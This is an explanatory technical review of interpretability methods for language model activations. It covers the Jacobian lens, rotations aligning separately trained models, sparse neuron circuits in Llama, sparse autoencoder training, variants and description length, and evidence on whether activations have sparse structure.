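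They chose 25 J-lens vectors because, for a typical activation in the middle layers, adding more improved the approximation no more than adding random directions did. With 25 vectors, the J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain. They also tested vectors for individual concepts. They computed each one by taking the activation after a request to talk about the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. With 16 J-lens vectors, the J-space part accounted for a median of 6–7% of a concept vector's variance.

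The second figure needs a baseline, because a large set of directions can account for a small part of almost any vector. At a width of 4,096, the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would account for about 6% of a random vector's squared length. The share would be smaller in a wider model, and the width of Sonnet 4.5 is not public. The 10% figure already excludes this effect, but the 6–7% figure appears not to.

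Experiments give better evidence that the J-space is special. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the chosen item for another of the same kind inside the activations. When they swapped only the J-space parts of the two concept vectors, the new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders, rescaled to the same size. Part of this gap follows from the definition of J-lens vectors as the directions that promote words.

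An ablation test is less circular. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, cut accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. The model can evidently do tasks like these using the part of the activation that the lens doesn't describe.

The lens can name only single-token concepts. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a reader has to notice that they belong together. The list also doesn't show how concepts relate. Neuronpedia's interactive demonstration, *Jacobian lens*, prompts an open Qwen model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" would suggest how the model reached its answer, but the same words could appear during different reasoning. In roughly the first third of the layers,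 the lists are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model or the lens causes this.

Replications have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. Its author recommends the Jacobian lens mainly for generating hypotheses, and expects it to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. On GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the Jacobian lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and left open how the J-space depends on model size.

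### Rotations between trained models

Directions found in one model usually mean nothing in another, even one with the same architecture. The rotation symmetry of the residual stream makes this likely, since each training run starts from different random weights.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters and a width of 512. McCann applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one copy to the activations of another and measured the share of variance that the reconstructed activations explained. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

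McCann then ran the same text through both models and found the single rotation R that brought their activations closest together, by minimising

$$\lVert A_2 R - A_1 \rVert_F,$$

where each row of $A_1$ and $A_2$ is one token's activation, after centring. The table shows the range of averages across the places in the network where McCann measured.

| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
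| Variance explained by the other model's SAE | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Mean correlation of each latent's activity in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Latents with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The rotations looked almost completely random. For any rotation, the squared distance from the identity matrix is

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

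and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so the expected distance at width 512 is √1,024, or 32. The measured average was 31.99. The angles through which R turns the space also matched those of random rotations. But neither measure would reveal a small amount of structure, such as one model's outlier coordinate mapping to another's.

The recovery in explained variance is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a tiny model that McCann also studied, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation could therefore restore the score just by aligning the directions of greatest variance. The correlations between latents are a more direct test of individual features. They improve a great deal but remain modest.

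Pythia-70m is also very small, and McCann did not test models above ten billion parameters. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) provides partial support at a larger scale. Murphy and Brostow compared J-lens vectors in 56 pairs of language models from different families, with roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. Adding these vectors to the second model's activations steered its output 92% as effectively as adding vectors transferred by the best unrestricted linear map. The result covers only word directions, and the match is approximate.

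*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) finds a similar relation between models each trained on a single language. After one rotation, activations from the English and French models matched correctly 98.1% of the time at layer 8.

Even two checkpoints from the same training run may need aligning. McCann trained an SAE on Pythia-70m at step 3,000 and tested it on the same model at step 143,000. At layer 3, the explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. An analyst following a probe's direction through training therefore can't assume that it stays the same.

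### Circuits among feed-forward neurons

Feed-forward neurons have a privileged basis, so their axes are not arbitrary. Researchers have still tended to replace them with learned features because they considered single neurons too polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether this replacement is necessary for tracing circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour.

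They used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. "The parents", for example, should continue with "are", and "The parent" with "is". They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested them on 40 new pairs. The measure m was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they replaced every component outside it with its average value and computed

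$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with all the components replaced. If m is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything replaced and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 95%. They also replaced the circuit itself and left everything else intact, which should destroy the behaviour if the circuit is complete.

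About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the feed-forward blocks' outputs. Those coordinates lie along the axes of the residual stream, so the comparison also shows that these axes are poorly suited to this kind of analysis.

When Arora and colleagues selected neurons with a method called RelP, the neurons gave circuits of about the same size and faithfulness as features from published SAEs for the same model. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers for the given input, then multiplies the change in each neuron's value between the paired sentences by the gradient of m. With integrated gradients, a common way of estimating each component's importance, SAE features had a modest advantage. Some of the apparent benefit of learned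 features in earlier work may therefore have come from a poor method of selecting neurons.

A circuit can be sparse even when the activation is dense. Llama's neurons are almost never exactly zero, and the test leaves those outside the circuit at their average values. The test shows that only a few neurons matter for the difference between "is" and "are", and other neurons could matter for every other distinction the model makes.

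Arora and colleagues also traced a two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Of 257 neurons with high importance scores, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the neurons' values up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state. Arora and colleagues used automatically generated descriptions of the neurons but made the final selection by hand, and they acknowledge that the full circuits are still too large to interpret easily.

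These results contradict the claim that sparse circuits require learned codes, at least for feed-forward computation in simple tasks. They don't remove the need for such codes in the residual stream, which also contains the token's embedding and the attention heads' outputs.

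## Turning dense activations into sparse codes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents an activation as a long list of latents, nearly all of them zero. Each latent scales one direction in the SAE's dictionary. For a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, an SAE might have 65,536 latents, with 64 of them non-zero for any one token.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) traces the method to 1996, when Olshausen and Field fitted a sparse code to natural images. The code's directions turned out to be small, oriented patterns like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. In 2023, Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. applied SAEs to the activations of language models.

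### A longer code that takes fewer bits

The SAE's code has 16 times as many entries as the activation, but it is compressed in the sense that it takes fewer bits to store, because one can leave out the zeros.

Storing 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits. For the sparse code, one records which latents are active and how large they are. Picking out one of 65,536 latents takes 16 bits, because 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and 8 bits are enough for a rough value. With 64 active latents, the total is

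64 × (16 + 8) = 1,536 bits,

or about 43 times less.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose judging SAEs by this number, the description length, instead of by sparsity alone. Their approximate upper bound for one token is

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where B is the number of bits per value and D the number of latents. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per value, the bound is 1,405 bits. GPT-2's 768 coordinates take 5,376 bits at the same precision.

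Sparsity alone always favours a lower L0. To keep the error the same, however, a lower L0 usually requires a larger dictionary, which makes each latent more expensive to pick out. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. L0 is then 1, but the index takes about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The SAE's code is still shorter after the correction.)

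### What the comparison leaves out

The 65,536 bits reproduce the activation exactly, whereas the 1,536 bits only approximate it. A fairer comparison allows both codes the same error. By a standard result in information theory, a code that may lose a share ε of the variance needs at most

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits for a vector of width d, provided that it encodes many vectors together. If the SAE loses 20% of the variance, a dense code with the same error needs at most about 4,755 bits. The SAE's advantage shrinks from 43-fold to about threefold. The GPT-2 SAE explains 93% of the variance, and the corresponding limit for a dense code is about 1,470 bits, hardly more than the SAE's 1,405.

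The comparison also leaves out the size of the dictionary. Its 65,536 directions of 4,096 numbers each contain about 268 million weights, or 4.3 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. The encoder that computes the code has as many weights again, but decoding the activations requires only the dictionary. If the SAE saves 3,200 bits per token over a good dense code, the total savings exceed the dictionary's size after about 1.3 million tokens, which is a small amount of text for a language model.

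A dictionary can also be much smaller if each direction has only a few non-zero coordinates. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) trained SAEs of this kind, with the positions of those coordinates chosen at random before training. On Qwen2.5 3B, directions with 7 non-zero coordinates out of 2,048 kept 84% of an ordinary SAE's score for preserving the model's predictions.

Fel and colleagues count all the costs. Their description length for an activation x is

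$$L(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(z) + L(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D),$$

where the terms cover which k of G units are active, their values z, the remaining error r, and the dictionary D spread over N tokens. The first term is lower than k separate indices would suggest, because the order of the active units doesn't matter. For 64 of 65,536 latents, it is about 728 bits instead of 1,024.

They applied this measure to DINOv3, a vision model, after testing how much error in its activations was acceptable. Image classification hardly got worse until about 20% of the variance was lost, but for depth estimation the limit was about 10%. With 20% of the variance lost, a code whose units were groups of two to four directions took fewer bits than an ordinary SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. A group needs only one index, however many of its directions are in use.

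So the saving in bits is modest in a fair comparison. Interpretability researchers want sparse codes mainly so that they can explain each latent separately and combine the explanations, which they can't do with the coordinates of a dense activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this property of sparse codes independent additivity.

### How training works

Training an SAE takes five steps, the last four of which repeat many thousands of times.

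1. Run the language model on a large body of text and collect the activations from one layer.
2. Multiply an activation x by the encoder matrix and add an offset for each latent.
3. Set most of the results to zero, either by applying ReLU or by keeping only the k largest. This gives the code f.
4. Multiply f by the decoder matrix, whose columns are the dictionary's directions, and add another offset. This gives the reconstruction x̂.
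5. Measure the squared error between x and x̂, add a penalty for active latents if the variant uses one, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where σ is the function that sets entries to zero. Nobody labels the text or tells the SAE which features to look for.

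The squared error gives long vectors the most weight, so the Qwen team discarded activations of extreme length, according to its report on its SAEs, *Qwen-Scope* (2026). In two of the models, these activations came mostly from the first token. Training also usually keeps every dictionary direction at length one. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce a penalty on the size of its latents by halving their values and doubling the length of their directions.

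Dead latents receive no gradient. To revive them, *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) adds a loss term that trains the inactive latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. The term has a weight of 1/32, so it has little influence on the main reconstruction. Qwen-Scope uses the same weight, and almost all of its SAEs ended training with a negligible number of dead latents.

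The encoder replaces the slow search for the k best latents with a single matrix multiplication. Mendoza-Smith tried a slower method that adds one latent at a time and recomputes all the values after each addition. This method reconstructed activations better than the encoder did with the same dictionary, so part of an SAE's error comes from its encoder.

### An example by hand

In the toy model of width four, French with a value of 4 and quotation marks with a value of 2 gave the activation (3, −1, 3, 1). Suppose a slightly different activation, (3.1, −1, 2.9, 1.2), goes into an SAE with six latents. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each latent's direction and adds no offsets.

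| Direction | Encoder output | ReLU only | Top 2 | Best code with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, −½, ½, ½), French | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| (½, ½, ½, −½), quotation marks | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| (½, ½, −½, ½) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, −½, −½, −½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | | 1.44 | 0.04 | 2.92 |

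Keeping the top two latents gives the reconstruction

4.1 × (½, −½, ½, ½) + 1.9 × (½, ½, ½, −½) = (3, −1.1, 3, 1.1).

The reconstruction differs from the activation by 0.1 in every coordinate. The squared error is 0.04, or 0.2% of the activation's squared length of 20.46. The code has six entries, compared with the activation's four, but only two are non-zero, one for each of the two features.

ReLU alone does worse because it keeps the last latent, whose direction overlaps with the French direction. Its value of 1.2 therefore adds something the other latents already account for. In training, gradient updates would lower the latent's offset or rotate its direction until this stopped.

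### What the variants change

The first language-model SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the latents' values to the loss. If a single latent has a direction of length one, an ideal value of a and an actual value of f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 2.4, the penalty lowers 4.1 to 2.9 and 1.9 to 0.7. It removes the weak latents but also shrinks the strong ones, which causes the large error in the table.

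TopK keeps the k largest latents at their full values, so the researcher sets L0 directly. JumpReLU keeps every latent that exceeds a learned threshold, also at its full value. In the example, a threshold of 1.5 would give the same code as TopK with k = 2.

A fixed k gives every token the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, with encoder outputs of 4.1, 1.9 and 1.2 for the first and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. TopK keeps two for each token, whereas BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, three from the first token and one from the second.

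Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct each activation several times, using, for example, only the first thousand latents, then only the first four thousand, and so on. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors. The early latents therefore have to cover broad features, while the later ones can add detail. The loss of an ordinary wide SAE doesn't favor keeping a general latent for animals if the SAE can use separate ones for dogs, birds and fish.

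*Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several variants on Pythia 160M with about 32 active latents per token. Agreement in the table is the similarity between dictionaries trained from different random seeds.

| Variant | Variance explained | Agreement between seeds | Duplicate directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 84% | 0.82 | 247 |
| TopK | 90% | 0.78 | 15 |
| BatchTopK | 91% | 0.78 | 13 |
| Matryoshka | 90% | 0.67 | 0 |

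ReLU reconstructs least well, as the shrinkage would suggest, but its dictionaries are the most reproducible. The other three reconstruct about equally well, so a researcher choosing among them has to look at the latents themselves.

### Recent releases

Training good SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive, so most researchers use published ones. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's suite for the five Gemma 3 models. It covers every layer and reads activations in three places, including the residual stream. The suite uses Matryoshka training, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page. Qwen-Scope, released in 2026, covers every layer of seven Qwen models.

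| Suite | Models | Latents per SAE | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |

Qwen-Scope's SAEs for Qwen3 8B have the same dimensions as the worked example, with about 65,000 latents for 4,096 coordinates. The model has 36 layers, so a set with one SAE per layer contains about 19 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model itself.

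Users have measured how well some of these SAEs reconstruct activations. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports a reconstruction error of about 14% for Gemma Scope 2 on two Gemma models, and about 34% for Qwen-Scope at layer 31 of Qwen3 8B. Reconstruction errors are comparable only if they are calculated the same way. Mendoza-Smith, for example, divides the length of the error by the length of the activation. By that definition, an error of 34% means that the squared length of the error is about 12% of the squared length of the activation.

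The other common measure is loss recovered, the ratio that Wang and colleagues used for projections, with zeroed activations as the baseline. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that a set of SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B, with 69 active latents on average, explained 77.6% of the variance and recovered 98.3% of the loss, averaged over the layers.

Setting a whole activation to zero increases the loss so much that an SAE can recover 98.3% of that increase and still make the model noticeably worse. If the normal loss were 2 and zeroing the activation raised it to 12, the SAE would add 0.17 to the normal loss, making the model's perplexity about 19% higher.

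Variance explained doesn't predict this damage well. Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE per model, across all layers, for several models, with 32 active latents. The GPT-2 SAE left 9.3% of the variance unexplained and raised the loss by 0.76, while the Llama 3.2 3B SAE left 29.9% unexplained but raised the loss by only 0.35.

Massive activations can also inflate variance explained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* separates the first principal component, which holds a share w₁ of the variance, from everything else. SAEs reconstruct that component almost perfectly, so

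$$\text{share missed outside the component} \approx \frac{\text{total share missed}}{1 - w_1}.$$

In Qwen2.5 7B, w₁ is about 99.9%. An SAE that explained 99.96% of the total variance therefore missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. When the test included activations of extreme length, the share of variance that Qwen-Scope missed outside the first component was typically about 99 times the share it missed overall. Removing those activations, about 0.8% of the sample, lowered the ratio to about 1.03. For Gemma Scope 2, the typical ratio was 2.1.

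### Sparsity against fidelity

Allowing more active latents improves the reconstruction, with diminishing returns. In the hand example, one latent captures 82% of the activation's squared length and two capture 99.8%.

McDougall and colleagues plot this trade-off for the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, using SAEs that vary in L0 and dictionary size. Increasing either one improves fidelity but has little effect on how well automatic descriptions of the latents predict their activations. In all the Gemma models, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raises the loss more than replacing the output of an attention or feed-forward block, even though the share of variance missed is about the same. A likely reason is that an error in the stream affects everything earlier layers have written, not just one block's contribution.

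Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* model card recommends SAEs with 64,000 or 256,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks, although the highest L0 would be best judging by this curve alone.

#### When L0 is wrong

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE trained with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. A small example shows how this can happen when L0 is too low. Suppose feature A is present in every text and feature B in half of them. Each has a value of 1 when present, and their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. If its latents' directions match the two features, it has to leave one feature out whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.5. If it replaces B's direction with (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct both kinds of text almost exactly. Training therefore favors a latent that mixes A and B, and no latent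 represents B alone.

An L0 that is too high causes a different problem. Suppose only A is present but the SAE uses two latents. It can reconstruct (1, 0) as

0.625 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.625 × (0.8, −0.6).

The error is zero, but neither direction is the feature's own, and other pairs of directions would do equally well.

On tokens with massive activations, most of the vector lies along one direction, but a TopK SAE with k = 64 still activates 64 latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B, about 63 of the 64 were at least slightly aligned with that direction. The aligned latents differed between training runs.

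An L1 penalty discourages such solutions. The two values in the example add up to 1.25, whereas a single latent along (1, 0) has a value of only 1. When the study added an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2, L0 stayed close to 64 and the reconstruction was about as good as before, but the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another training run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

Pushing L0 down can also split features. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that are each on or off. An SAE could have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version always has a lower L0, because it uses one latent instead of two when both features are on.

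Description length is a more sensible way to decide whether a combination of features should get its own latent. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, recording which latents are active takes an average of 0.938 bits per token with one latent per feature and 0.954 with a third latent for the combination, so the third latent doesn't help. If both features are active together on 8% of tokens, three latents take only 0.685 bits, so the third latent is worth adding.

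Ayonrinde and colleagues saw the same pattern in SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The latents resembled whole digits from the training data when L0 was very low, and were small fragments when it was high. An SAE with an intermediate L0 gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

### What researchers can do with the code

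With a trained SAE, researchers can search a corpus for texts that activate a given latent, or list the latents active in a given text. To label a latent, they usually give a language model the texts that activate it most and ask for a short description. McDougall and colleagues test these descriptions by having a model use them to predict which new texts will activate the latent. Descriptions of rarely active latents tend to score higher.

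To intervene on one latent, researchers add a multiple of its direction to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent i, and a negative α suppresses it. *Qwen-Scope* describes a case in which a Qwen3 model received an English prompt but slipped into Chinese partway through its answer. Ranking the latents by their activity in that answer led to one associated with Chinese. Suppressing it during generation kept the answer in English.

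The report also tests this more systematically. In five models, the encoder's output for the Chinese latent rose over the tokens before an unwanted switch. Subtracting the latent's direction just before the switch made switching less frequent, while subtracting an unrelated language's direction had almost no effect.

The Qwen team then used the latents in training, penalising unusually high activity in those for a language that the text didn't contain. In one comparison, the share of answers with unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in Qwen3 1.7B, and from 0.96% to 0.66% in the 8B model. A baseline with a different penalty reached 0.53% and 0.70%, so the SAE's advantage was clear only in the smaller model. The team had found the language latents by comparing their activity on texts in known languages, and one could have fitted a linear probe to such labelled texts instead.

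Researchers can also use the dictionary to find latents that a dataset does not activate. The Qwen team identified safety-related latents that its training examples did not activate, and generated new examples from the latents' descriptions. Fine-tuning on 4,000 ordinary safety examples and 4,000 of these new ones gave 77.75% accuracy in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was 72% with 4,000 synthetic examples that did not target particular latents, and 78.75% with 120,000 ordinary examples.

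Even a sparse code produces too many latent activations to read for long texts. With 64 active latents per token, a 1,000-token answer has 64,000 activations, and many of them concern syntax or word choice. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes using SAEs to investigate transcripts of worrying behaviour, where latents for distress or awareness of being tested can be informative. To shorten the list, the researchers averaged the residual stream over each conversation turn and trained an SAE on the averages.

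In one test, the model wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9. The most active latents in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the top latent in the averaged version was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

A language model judge preferred the averaged latents as a complete description of a turn in 77% of comparisons. However, the averaged latents were worse for picking out the right turn from ten candidates, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary latents, which often correspond to specific words or phrases.

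## Whether activations really have a sparse description

A TopK SAE with k = 64 represents every vector it receives with at most 64 active latents, even if the vector is random noise. A sparse code is therefore no evidence that the activation itself has sparse structure. The argument that activations do have sparse structure depends on four premises: features add up as directions, only a few are active on any one token, there are more features than dimensions, and a trained dictionary recovers them. Each premise can fail while the others hold. For example, features could be rarely active but lie along curves rather than straight directions, or they could be sparse directions that SAEs fail to find.

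### Do features add as directions?

A model that predicts line breaks in fixed-width text has to track how many characters the current line contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The average activations for the 150 possible counts lay on a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though the averages did not lie along a single direction.

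This curve is a one-dimensional manifold, because the count alone determines the position along it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues argue that the curve is an efficient compromise, because a single direction wouldn't separate neighbouring counts well enough and 150 perpendicular directions would use too many dimensions. The model also uses the curve to decide where to break lines. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line. Removing that part had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break.

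The counter is consistent with the idea that features add. The model adds a vector for the count to everything else in the stream, and that vector stays within a fixed six-dimensional subspace. But the counter contradicts the narrower assumption that each feature has one fixed direction and varies only in size.

#### Describing a curve with latents

The same counter also has a sparse description. In a dictionary of ten million latents, ten tracked the character count, each over its own range. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between 45 and 65. For most counts, two latents were active at once, and combining them reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

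In general, a manifold has a sparse description if a few neighbouring directions can approximate every stretch of it. Take a circle in a plane. Four latents along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) reproduce every point exactly, with at most two active. If only one latent may be active, the worst-placed points lie halfway between two directions. With n evenly spaced latents, these points lose a share of their squared length equal to

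$$\sin^2(\pi/n),$$

which is 50% for four latents, 6.7% for 12 and 0.8% for 36. Pressure towards sparsity therefore favours many narrow latents over a few broad ones.

However, a list of 36 latents doesn't show that they form a circle, or which ones are neighbours. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues call this the "complexity tax". In Claude, some attention heads detect the approaching end of a line by rotating the curve for the character count until it lines up with the curve for the line width. Described in latents, this one rotation becomes a long list of interactions between individual count latents and individual width latents.

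*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold. A small group of latents can span the manifold's subspace (capture), separate latents can cover separate stretches of the manifold (shattering), or many overlapping latents can represent it jointly (dilution). In tests on artificial mixtures of known manifolds in 128 dimensions, capture peaked at about four active latents.

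Shi and colleagues' survey found mostly dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. With five types of SAE, the variance explained kept rising as more latents were included, far beyond the number of dimensions each manifold occupied. Most of the dictionaries represented calendar years with some latents for decades and others for final digits. Reassembling such a manifold first requires identifying the latents that belong to it. For colours, days and temperatures, statistics on which latents activate together identified the groups, but the similarity of the latents' directions did not.

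Not every curve in the activations is a single feature, though. The circle of months that Prieto and colleagues found came from compressing separate word features that tend to occur together. Experiments on the model can help determine whether a curve is a single feature, but they may not be conclusive. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, transferring only the circular part for days or months from one prompt to another had most of the effect of transferring the whole layer. This shows that the circle carries the information, but it doesn't show that the model computes by moving around the circle.

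#### Separate subspaces for separate parts

Small transformers provide clearer evidence that features add. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated token sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. Each token stood for one combination of the five outputs, and nothing in the data marked the processes as separate. To predict the next token, a model has to estimate the current state of each process. Each process has three states, so the estimate takes two numbers, because two probabilities determine the third. Tracking the processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, whereas tracking every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

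In a transformer of width 120, about ten dimensions held 95% of the variance, and each process had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. A model of width 480, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. Shai and colleagues then linked the processes so that tracking them separately lost some information. Models still learned the separate subspaces first and added dimensions later.

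The five parts add together, but each is a plane rather than a single direction. All five are in use on every token and fit easily into the available width, so these models need neither sparsity nor superposition. Ordinary text involves far more than five topics and grammatical properties, most of which are irrelevant to any given word, so sparse features would be more useful in language models.

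### Are only a few features active at once?

SAEs regularly learn some latents that activate on 10% to 50% of tokens, despite the pressure towards sparsity. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense latents are an artifact of training. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace spanned by latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They then removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder.

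The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Dense latents came back when the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents was removed instead. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. Something in the dense latents' subspace of the residual stream therefore causes them, so they are not an artifact that SAE training would produce on any data.

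Most of the densest latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them for a quantity that takes both signs. If the activation's value along some direction is 3 on one token and −2 on the next, one latent has the value 3 on the first token and its partner has the value 2 on the second. To measure this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues compared each latent i with every other latent j:

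$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where e is a latent's encoder vector and d its dictionary direction. A perfectly opposed pair scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents that were active on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

Some dense latents track quantities that a model could use on any token, such as the distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph. One pair in the last layer affects how confident the prediction is, while hardly favouring any particular next token. It does this mainly by changing the length of the activation vector, by which the final normalisation divides everything else.

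Other dense latents, in the middle layers, seem to have no fixed meaning. Steering the model along one of their directions made it write about one of the topics in its prompt, but the topic differed from prompt to prompt. For the pairs that steered best, a language model judge compared the output with passages that had activated each latent. The judge was unsure which latent the output matched in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suggest that such a direction could act as a register, a slot that holds the current topic. If so, no single description of the latent would be correct for all texts.

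Dense latents make up a sizeable part of each token's code, even though they are rare in the dictionary, as defenders of sparse codes can point out. The study's figures for layer 25 imply that less than 1% of the dictionary is dense, or about 120 of 16,384 latents. Each of these is active on more than one token in ten, so an average token has at least 12 of them active.

#### A dense path beside the SAE

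At the ICML conference in 2026, Deng, Jin and colleagues presented a way to keep this dense part out of the sparse code, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*. They added a second path that compresses the activation x to 24 numbers and expands them again, with no sparsity requirement:

$$\hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + ABx.$$

Here f is the usual sparse code, B maps the activation to the 24 numbers, and A maps them back to full width. The test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which is 2,304 dimensions wide, so the dense path covers about 1% of them.

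The number of dense latents fell by up to 84%. At the same L0, the remaining latents also did better on two tests of how well they isolate concepts. One of these tests, targeted probe perturbation, is weak evidence. Shi and colleagues describe an audit that found the test's scores can get worse as an SAE trains and recommended against using the test.

The dense path mostly captured the strongest principal components and the outlier dimensions. Removing this dense part raised the model's cross-entropy (its average loss per token) 7.5-fold. Removing the top 24 principal components, which point in nearly the same directions, raised it only 2.8-fold, and removing the 787 latents of an ordinary sparse dictionary most closely aligned with the dense part raised it 2.9-fold.

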